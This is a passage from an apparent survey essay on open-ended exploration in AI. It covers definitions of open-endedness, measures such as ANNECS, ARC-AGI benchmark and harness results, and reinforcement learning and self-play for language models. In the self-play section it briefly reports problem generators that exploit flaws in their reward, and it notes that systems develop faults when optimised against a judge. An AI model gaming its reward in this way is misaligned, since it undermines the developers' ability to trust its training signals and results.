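The case for using a model to judge interestingness is strongest when it only has to reject obvious repetition. OMNI did this almost as well as an ideal judge, and even an imperfect filter can avoid much unnecessary training. People also seem to agree about what is interesting more than one might expect. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds that mathematicians largely share criteria, and that individual authors differ more than subfields do.

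High agreement between models and people may not mean that they find the same things interesting, though. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) found that GPT-4o's judgements of whether an image was interesting usually matched people's, but both rated almost every image as interesting. If a person and a model each independently picked 95 per cent of images at random as interesting, their ratings would match 90.5 per cent of the time.

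A model may also have learned which results became famous rather than what made them interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* raises this problem for mathematics, where a judge might remember a well-known theorem instead of assessing it. An explorer has to judge a discovery before anyone knows where it will lead, so it can't rely on fame.

A single judge may also narrow the search. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of language models. The models captured some of people's judgements but generally did not reproduce how much people differ. Picbreeder depended on these differences, because an image could survive if it interested just one user. Suppose one person in 20 would like a certain image. A judge that predicts the typical opinion would reject it every time, but if 100 people see it, the chance that at least one likes it is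 over 99 per cent. The 1,000 personalities were meant to recover this variety, and they partly succeeded.

Optimising against a judge makes all of these problems worse. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system trains to satisfy it, and they propose correcting the model with regular human feedback. The noisy images in Earle and colleagues' archives appeared even though nobody had trained the agents to earn higher ratings, which is an early sign of the problem. A model's judgement is therefore a reasonable way to filter tasks, but a poor reward to maximise without outside checks.

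### Open-ended search in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can provide one such check. Stanley now leads a nine-person open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, a company that develops AI to run scientific research in automated laboratories. The company's *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes projects on mRNA medicines and quantum dots, which are tiny crystals used in electronics. One team member is building software that records the ideas a language model has already generated and prompts it for different ones. The laboratories then test the models' ideas.

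Two of the criterion's three parts have counterparts here. The record of past ideas encourages diversity, and choosing a useful material or medicine provides grounding. Team member David D'Ambrosio remarks that weird algorithms often work only in toy problems, and that real experiments expose their false assumptions.

Strong grounding could still discard stepping stones. Another member, Thomas Sheppard, once worked for a company that used machine learning to improve its recipes for synthetic diamonds. One batch looked poor enough to throw away, but Sheppard kept analysing it and found the samples the company needed.

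Lila Sciences has not shown in this account that its approach finds better materials or medicines than ordinary optimization. It planned to publish papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper that covers how to judge the interestingness of ideas. An experiment can establish that a new crystal glows at a certain wavelength, but someone still has to decide whether the finding is worth pursuing. The company expects people to keep setting priorities, allocating resources and checking that the results make sense.

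## Defining and measuring open-endedness

People can often recognise an interesting discovery, but it is harder to tell whether a system will keep making them. The tests from artificial life do not apply easily to other systems. Bedau and colleagues' statistics track how long the components of an evolving world survive, and Soros and Stanley's four conditions describe what such a world needs to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover a game-playing agent or a research laboratory, so they based it on how well an observer can predict what the system will produce next.

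### Novelty and learnability for an observer

The system produces a series of outputs, such as images, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. The observer, a person or a program, studies the outputs so far and predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error, or loss, in predicting output T after seeing only the first t outputs, and let E be the average over anything random. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

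- **Novelty.** For every t and every later output T, there is an output T′ after T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable always lies ahead.
- **Learnability.** For every output T, and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history always improves the prediction.

These are the average errors for one invented system:

| Outputs seen so far | Error on output 4 | Error on output 5 | Error on output 6 |
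|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row (novelty) and shrink down each column (learnability). If this pattern continues forever, the system is open-ended. The system can still be open-ended if it produces an occasional easy output, as long as a later output is harder than all those before it.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper makes the later ones easier to predict.

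This kind of novelty differs from behavioural novelty, which is a distance between behaviours. A robot that stops one metre further along a corridor on every run keeps earning a novelty score in novelty search, even though an observer can soon predict each stop exactly. Learnability here describes a whole series of outputs and the person or program watching them, whereas task learnability, p(1 − p), describes one task for one agent at one moment. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a system that followed Jiang and colleagues' three-term criterion would be open-ended by their own definition.

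### Noise, Wikipedia, AlphaGo and language models

The noisy television, which traps agents that seek surprise, fails the novelty condition because every future screen is equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of noise, the next channel may well be a surprise. But the television is not learnable, because seeing more of the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one.

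Some random processes still meet both conditions. One example is a dot that moves one step left or right at random every second along an endless line. The best guess of its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps in between, which gives exactly the errors in the table. For practical use, Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable randomness from the loss, as some curiosity methods do. This change would exclude the dot.

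Wikipedia is open-ended only for a while, even when read in a sensible order. If the subject is narrow, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader eventually understands every article and nothing is novel. On a broad subject, the reader's memory fills up before that happens. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history no longer improves prediction.

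For AlphaGo, the outputs are the successive versions of its policy during training. They are novel to expert players because they win with moves that a professional would rarely choose. Players who study the program's games get better at playing against it, but further training then produces a version that beats them. Hughes and colleagues therefore count AlphaGo as open-ended. The evidence for learnability is indirect, because players could win more often without predicting later versions more accurately.

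The result also depends on the observer. An observer who knew perfect play, and judged each version only by its results against that play, would never be surprised. An average player would be surprised early on but would eventually stop learning anything from such an unusual style.

Hughes and colleagues give a language model trained once on a fixed dataset as an example of a system that is not open-ended. They argue that since the model learned the patterns in the data, an observer could learn them too, and the model's output would then no longer surprise that observer. People may not notice this because no one can remember that much text. They accept that the argument weakens if the model receives new information in its prompt and something outside the model checks its ideas.

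They also wrote in 2024 that these models were poor at producing new and correct solutions, as narrow tasks such as planning showed, but that observation is out of date. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The argument about fixed data can still hold, since current models also learn by reinforcement and can test their ideas with tools, but it now describes few of the systems people use.

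### Finite time horizons

Because no observer can watch forever, Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness over a time horizon τ. A system is finitely open-ended if its outputs before time τ meet their conditions, and infinitely open-ended if this holds however large τ is. They estimate that AdA's horizon was about a month.

No system can satisfy the finite version as literally stated, because the last output before τ has no later one to exceed it. One easy fix is to require new peaks of surprise only until shortly before τ. A more serious problem is that almost any learner qualifies over a short enough period. A robot learning its first maze, for example, might count as open-ended for an afternoon. Calling a system open-ended therefore conveys little without stating the time horizon and the observer.

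### A simpler definition

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give a less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. A process is open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. The observer does not have to learn anything from it. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because another new one always follows.

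The definition is deliberately minimal because earlier authors had bundled open-endedness with other properties, such as autonomy or the ability to form abstractions. It separates open-endedness from continual learning, for example. An agent that moves between the same three mazes forever, forgetting each one as it leaves, keeps learning without encountering anything new.

The drawback is that trivial processes qualify. An agent could set itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3. Another could aim for speeds ever closer to its maximum. The counting agent doesn't qualify under Hughes and colleagues' definition, because an observer who understands counting can predict every later goal. But their novelty requirement can also be met by ever smaller increases in the observer's prediction error, which could rise forever through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on without reaching 1.

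Sigaud and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to have the observer count only substantial or interesting differences. The second is to require new kinds of goals as well as new goals. For example, a robot that has been choosing places to reach might start choosing sounds to make. They concede that a process could also produce trivial new kinds of goals, and that further conditions would be needed.

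### Undecidability

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, replace the observer with mathematical measures of complexity. They study computable systems with infinitely many possible states, in which each state determines the next. They call a system adapted to its environment at a given time if a short program could compute the environment from the system's state.

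A system is open-ended in the weaker sense if, at every point in time, it will later become more complex than it is then. A program that lists every possible string of 0s and 1s in order meets this condition under many measures of complexity. Strong open-endedness also requires that complexity never falls by much.

Their main results use measures that rate random strings as simple. One of these, sophistication, is roughly the length of the part of a description that captures structure, leaving out the part that is just data. The code of a good chess program has a lot of structure. A thousand zeros have almost none, and neither do the results of a thousand coin tosses, even though the tosses need a long description.

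The theorem concerns a system that keeps returning to adapted states whose complexity grows in the strong sense. No algorithm can compute the times at which it will be adapted, and any algorithm that tries can identify only finitely many of them. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an algorithm could compute the time of the i-th adapted state for every i.
2. Anyone could then reconstruct that state from the algorithm, the system's rules and the number i.
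3. The algorithm and the rules have a fixed length, so only i can add complexity as the system runs.
4. For infinitely many values, i looks random, so it adds data but hardly any structure.
5. The complexity of those states therefore stays almost flat, which contradicts the assumption of strong growth.

This rules out a general method for forecasting all the successes of a strongly open-ended system, even with complete knowledge of its rules and starting point. It still allows for building an agent that keeps improving, and for recognising an improvement after it happens. Real computers have finitely many states, and a learning agent that takes in data from the world is not a closed system. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also give only one example of a strongly open-ended system, and no computer could run it, because each step requires solving the halting problem (deciding whether any given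 program will ever stop).

Nobody has written down a complete criterion for exploration, but the theorem does not prove that one is impossible. A criterion only has to pick a useful next task, which is much easier than computing an infinite list of future successes.

### Objections and replies

If open-endedness depends on the observer, two observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended without either being wrong. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with far more knowledge understands them but finds nothing new.

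They reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. For example, one could measure how well people predict a system's outputs. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones. Fixing the observer is a good answer, but the appeal to Solomonoff induction is less helpful, because no computer can carry it out and an approximation might take far too long to converge.

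The choice of loss matters just as much, because it determines which parts of an output count as interesting. A typographer's loss might depend mostly on a paper's font, which a student would ignore. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowing the system, which prevents anyone from tailoring it to get the desired answer, but they otherwise leave the choice open. Anyone who applies the definition therefore still needs a source for judgements of interestingness, such as human ratings or a language model.

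Another objection is that no finite run can confirm a property that must hold forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new goals an agent has discovered or mastered and extrapolating the curve. If the curve approaches a constant, the agent is not open-ended, whereas steady or even logarithmic growth is evidence that it is. But a slowly rising curve may be about to flatten, and the plot alone cannot show whether it will. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by judging open-endedness over a finite horizon, which seems the better choice for experiments.

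Neither definition guarantees any gain in capability. The wandering dot can't do anything, and Wikipedia does not become more skilled while someone reads it. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their definition "does not imply any form of performance progress". Hughes and colleagues treat open-endedness and generality as separate properties and describe AlphaGo as open-ended but not general. Evidence of open-endedness is therefore not by itself evidence that an agent is becoming more generally capable, which has to be tested separately.

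### Counting solved environments

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measures progress by counting challenges. Its algorithm extends POET and generates the ground of each obstacle course with a small neural network, similar to those that produce Picbreeder's images, so the terrain is no longer limited to a few types of obstacle.

It also measures a course's novelty by the order in which the walkers finish rather than by the course's shape. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, but C, B, A among high stumps. The program converts the ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 and measures the distance between the two lists, which here is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A course that looked different from flat ground but produced the same ranking would be at distance 0 from it.

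The measure of progress is ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets two conditions:

1. When the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker so far, including archived ones.
2. Some walker eventually solves it.

If a run creates ten sufficiently novel courses, but three are too easy for an earlier walker and two remain unsolved, ANNECS rises by 5. A system cannot raise the count by repeating old challenges or inventing impossible ones.

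Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of POET over five runs each. Their counts rose at similar rates at first. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because it was running out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. The enhanced version's count kept rising until the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Extrapolating from the first 10,000 rounds would therefore have given the wrong result for the original. Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced version to level off too, once it has generated every kind of ground that a walker can physically cross.

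*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) interprets a rising ANNECS as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing "novel and interesting environments". The count is better evidence of novelty than of interest, because neither of its conditions involves anyone judging whether an environment is interesting.

ANNECS can also rise without any agent becoming more general. A course counts if any walker solves it, and the walkers in Enhanced POET tend to specialise. If 100 walkers each solved one course and failed the other 99, ANNECS would be 100, and it would stay there even if they later forgot how to solve their courses. ANNECS works well as a measure of whether a system keeps inventing solvable challenges, but it needs to be paired with a test in which a single agent attempts both old and new courses.

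Sigaud and colleagues describe a test proposed by Cartoni and Baldassarre. An agent first spends a long time in an environment with no external goals or rewards. Researchers then give it tasks that represent everything the environment allows. The test measures what the agent gained from exploring on its own, and it lets researchers compare agents with very different histories. It does not show whether the agent would have kept learning if the first phase had lasted longer.

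### Benchmarks that run out

A fixed set of test questions makes models easy to compare, but only while they still get a fair number wrong. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of visual puzzles that are new to the systems being tested. According to Faisal, the winning score in the foundation's competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and the benchmark is now effectively saturated.

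A benchmark on which models score 24 per cent can register a fourfold increase, but once they score 91 per cent, the next model can gain at most nine points, however much better it is at such puzzles. The curve then flattens because few unsolved questions remain, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether models have stopped improving. Claims that gains from training on fixed data level off therefore need evidence from tests on which models still score well below the maximum.

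### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark can also test how well an agent explores. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of turn-based games in which the agent must discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and leading AI systems scored 0.26 per cent, according to Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*.

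Scores then rose very quickly, though they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and stores its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are results from ARC Prize and Faisal:

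| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Other teams found the same effect. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by building a more elaborate agent system around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's improvement to retained reasoning and condensed histories.

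The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. A provider adapter doesn't give the model the rules of a game. The model still has to experiment, work out what its moves do and guess what counts as winning, and the adapter helps it remember what it found. Human players also remember their earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra explored efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It described unfamiliar games to itself as compact logical rules and used those rules to plan. The fairest reading is that the scores belong to the model and harness together, and that the two columns measure different things.

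With an adapter, current systems can explore an unfamiliar game about as well as people or better. But people designed these games and gave each one an end, so the agent explores only within an environment and never has to decide which game is worth playing or invent another. A perfect score also does not rule out ordinary failures. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users still complained of faults in the model that achieved it.

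Models using provider adapters nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 within six months, although the standard harness still separates the leading models. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require agents to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Scoring it will be harder than checking whether a player has finished a level. If the designers write the answers in advance, they can test whether an agent rediscovers those ideas, but they will need another way to judge ideas they did not think of.

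## Exploration in the training of language models

Language models have advanced further than any of the maze robots or game-playing agents, which makes them the most important test of the argument for continual exploration. Pretraining relies mostly on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data by attempting problems, so exploration could add something at this stage. The argument gains support if exploration gives models abilities that pretraining did not, but if it only makes them use old abilities more reliably, progress should stop once they use those abilities every time.

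### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The most common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests to pass. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the better answers in each group of attempts more likely, as it did for K2-Horizon.

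In a widely used version called GRPO, the size of the change depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If p is the share of correct answers, the advantages of the correct ones add up to 8 × √(p(1 − p)). This total, and so the training signal, is largest on problems the model solves half the time, where the p(1 − p) score for task learnability is also highest.

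If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its ability.

The method can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra in 20 per cent of its attempts and with geometry in 1 per cent, and fails in the rest. A group of eight attempts will include no geometric solution 92 per cent of the time. Training makes algebra more likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, geometry tends to become rarer. This matters only when a problem requires geometry.

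*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of variety in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Before reinforcement learning, 16 answers to the same problem had an average of 15.6 different openings. Afterwards the average was 3.2, and the model habitually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

### Pass@k

To find out whether a model has gained an ability or only become more reliable, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

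chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02, a single attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but 256 attempts include at least one success 99.4 per cent of the time. Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, as in this invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
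| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Researchers don't know the true success rates, so they draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or about 0.53.

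### Evidence that training sharpens existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to compare base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

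They also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages it solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
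| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They suggest this happens because pretraining guides what the model tries. There are so many possible sequences of words that an answer unlike anything the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

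A model might guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had found at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

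Their table suggests another explanation for the narrowing, which may come partly from long training on a small, fixed set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself. After 150 steps, pass@256 on new problems had hardly changed, and a different training algorithm raised it slightly, to 69.7. Most of the fall in pass@256 came between steps 150 and 450, as the model kept training on the same 2,000 problems. In that period, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the new ones.

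### Evidence that training adds abilities

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem 59 per cent of the time.

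One could call this a new ability or a sharper version of five old ones. The base model always had a nonzero chance of success, so the ability would count as new under pass@k at k = 256 but old at k = 1,000,000. Part of the dispute is therefore about which k to use.

Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening more directly, using Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. If reinforcement learning only made a model's likely answers more likely, sampling more heavily from those answers should produce the same gain without training. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, but the sampling method did no better than always taking the most likely token. The sampling method helped a little on an easier mathematics test.

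They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
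| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

At k = 256, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. The base model could evidently carry out most of the work once a few decisions had been made for it. Reinforcement learning added only a little, but it did more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. The mixture is useful for diagnosis rather than as a practical method, because both models have to run at every step.

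Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems that models can solve. They gave five student models with 7 or 8 billion weights up to 256 attempts at each problem. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 10 problems that the student had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had not solved. The student learned from these solutions before going through reinforcement learning, and the cycle ran three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

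Despite the paper's title, this result supports Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning did better than its base model at every k. In both studies, the range of problems the model could solve grew when new information came from outside. But Cai and colleagues mention other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range without a teacher, so the limit may not apply to all reinforcement learning.

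Sharpening can make a model more general even if it adds no new abilities, as long as the model doesn't stop passing other tasks. Jiang and colleagues compare models by which tasks they pass, and a model whose success rate on a task rises from 2 to 60 per cent may now pass it. A user who cannot check 256 answers will also see a real improvement. These gains are limited, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

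### Models that set their own problems

If a fixed set of problems limits what a model can learn, the model could write new ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. For example, a program that sorts a list and removes the largest number turns the input 4, 9, 2 into the output 2, 4. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. Running the code checks each answer, so nobody has to supply solutions.

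The training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model receives a reward for each problem it proposes, based on the share of attempts p in which it then solves the problem:

reward for proposing = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. R-Zero has no program to check the answers. It treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, and q is the share of attempts that agree with it:

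reward for proposing = 1 − 2 × |q − ½|

R-Zero also subtracts a penalty if the Challenger writes many similar problems at once. Without that penalty, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Share of attempts that succeed or agree | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for problems that the model almost never solves, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward is highest when the Solver's answers are evenly split, whether or not any of them is correct. An ambiguous question can therefore earn the maximum reward, which is another version of the noisy television problem.

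Both methods produced substantial gains. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although this training used only code.

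"Zero data" applies only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. The Python interpreter that checks the answers never changes. The interpreter resembles the universal environment in Jiang and colleagues' footnote, which contains every task but does not indicate which are worth learning. Absolute Zero prompts the model to make each problem different from a few earlier ones, but does not measure whether anyone would care about the result.

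### How long the gains last

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds and recorded each model's average score on mathematics tests.

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

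Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later got worse. Larger models held out for longer.

One likely cause is that the Solver's most common answer, which served as the training label, became less reliable as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues checked samples against GPT-4o, which they assumed was always right. The share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The Solver was therefore rewarded for some wrong answers and, like the shopping assistant, learned from data shaped by its own mistakes. Label errors may not be the whole explanation, since the largest model kept improving while its labels got worse.

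Later work has found other causes. *R-Diverse* (2026) points to problems that only appear varied. Penalising similar problems within a batch doesn't stop the generator from repeating them in later rounds. Measuring similarity by wording also misses problems that look different but exercise the same skill, such as a question about trains and one about water tanks that both need the same equation. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau in long runs to problem generators that exploit flaws in their reward.

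Several 2026 methods try to prevent the decline:

- **Starting from easy problems.** *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method in which the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds instead of falling. But the model labels problems from an existing collection and doesn't invent any, and three rounds is also how long R-Zero's largest model kept improving.
- **Leaving the problem generator untrained.** Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, have a fixed model write and modify problems, and use the solver's results to decide which to keep. This worked about as well as R-Zero in less than half the time. Using a stronger model as the generator improved the solver further.
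- **Bringing in outside information.** Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, find that these loops often level off quickly because they produce more data without giving the model more to learn. They recommend enlarging the model as it learns and having it seek new material and tasks from outside.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems collapse by default when they don't filter their training data or don't tie their rewards to something real. Absolute Zero may be more stable than R-Zero because its code checker ties rewards to something real, while R-Zero's majority vote does not. Even with a reliable checker, a model may not learn anything new from the next problem.

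These results support the argument by suggesting that a model that generates endless problems is not necessarily exploring in an open-ended way, because the problems may differ only on the surface. But the results are weak evidence about larger systems, since the models were small and there were few rounds.

### More kinds of training environment

Developers can also widen the range of training tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building new environments with different rules. Only building new environments takes an agent beyond what the old rules allow.

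The clearest test starts with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training in ProRL, an especially long run of reinforcement learning on a large and varied dataset. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 new environments by hand, covering tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each can generate unlimited problems, and a program raises the difficulty whenever the model solves at least 90 per cent of the hardest current problems.

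Training in these environments raised the ProRL model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. The model could evidently still learn, so its old training data had been a large part of what limited its progress.

That comparison changed both the range of problems and the way their difficulty adapted. Zeng and colleagues therefore also varied the number of environments, up to 256, and tested models on 50 environments kept out of training. Training on more environments consistently improved the results.

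Studies of agents that use software tools found the same trend. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score in four areas from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But one would expect the second step to help less anyway, because it added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

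Adding environments often adds training data too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. *CompoWorld* (2026) kept the amount of data and the number of environments fixed. One model learned from 1,000 examples of tasks that each used a single environment, and another from 1,000 examples of tasks that combined several. The second model scored 17.5 per cent on a banking test, compared with 9.6 per cent for the first, and 33.3 per cent on an office automation test, compared with 12.8 per cent. On two tests, the single-environment examples left the model slightly worse than before training. The training was supervised, however, and the combined tasks were also more complex, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

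*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments with training on 25,000 real programming problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model achieved a higher pass@10 on programming and better results in mathematics with the synthetic set. The two sets differed in more than variety, but the result shows that a smaller, broader set can be better than a larger one.

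These studies are good evidence that the range of tasks limits what a model learns, and that widening it helps. None of them shows that the gains can continue indefinitely. A set of 400 or 1,978 environments is a static source of data once training begins, and the diminishing returns in *Agent-World* suggest that adding more environments of the same kind would eventually do little.

### Who does the exploring

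In RLVE, Absolute Zero and K2-Horizon, people did most of the exploration across environments, and the models explored within them. RLVE's model influences how hard the problems are, but people decided that it should learn to sort lists and solve Sudoku. Absolute Zero's model invents its own programs, within three types of problem that people chose. For K2-Horizon, people selected five kinds of work before training and prepared most of the questions.

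This is consistent with the argument of Jiang and colleagues, whose outer loop can include people. When developers notice that a model is bad at booking trains and build a booking environment, they are doing active collection. On this view, the whole laboratory is the system that explores, and its progress since 2022 fits the argument well.

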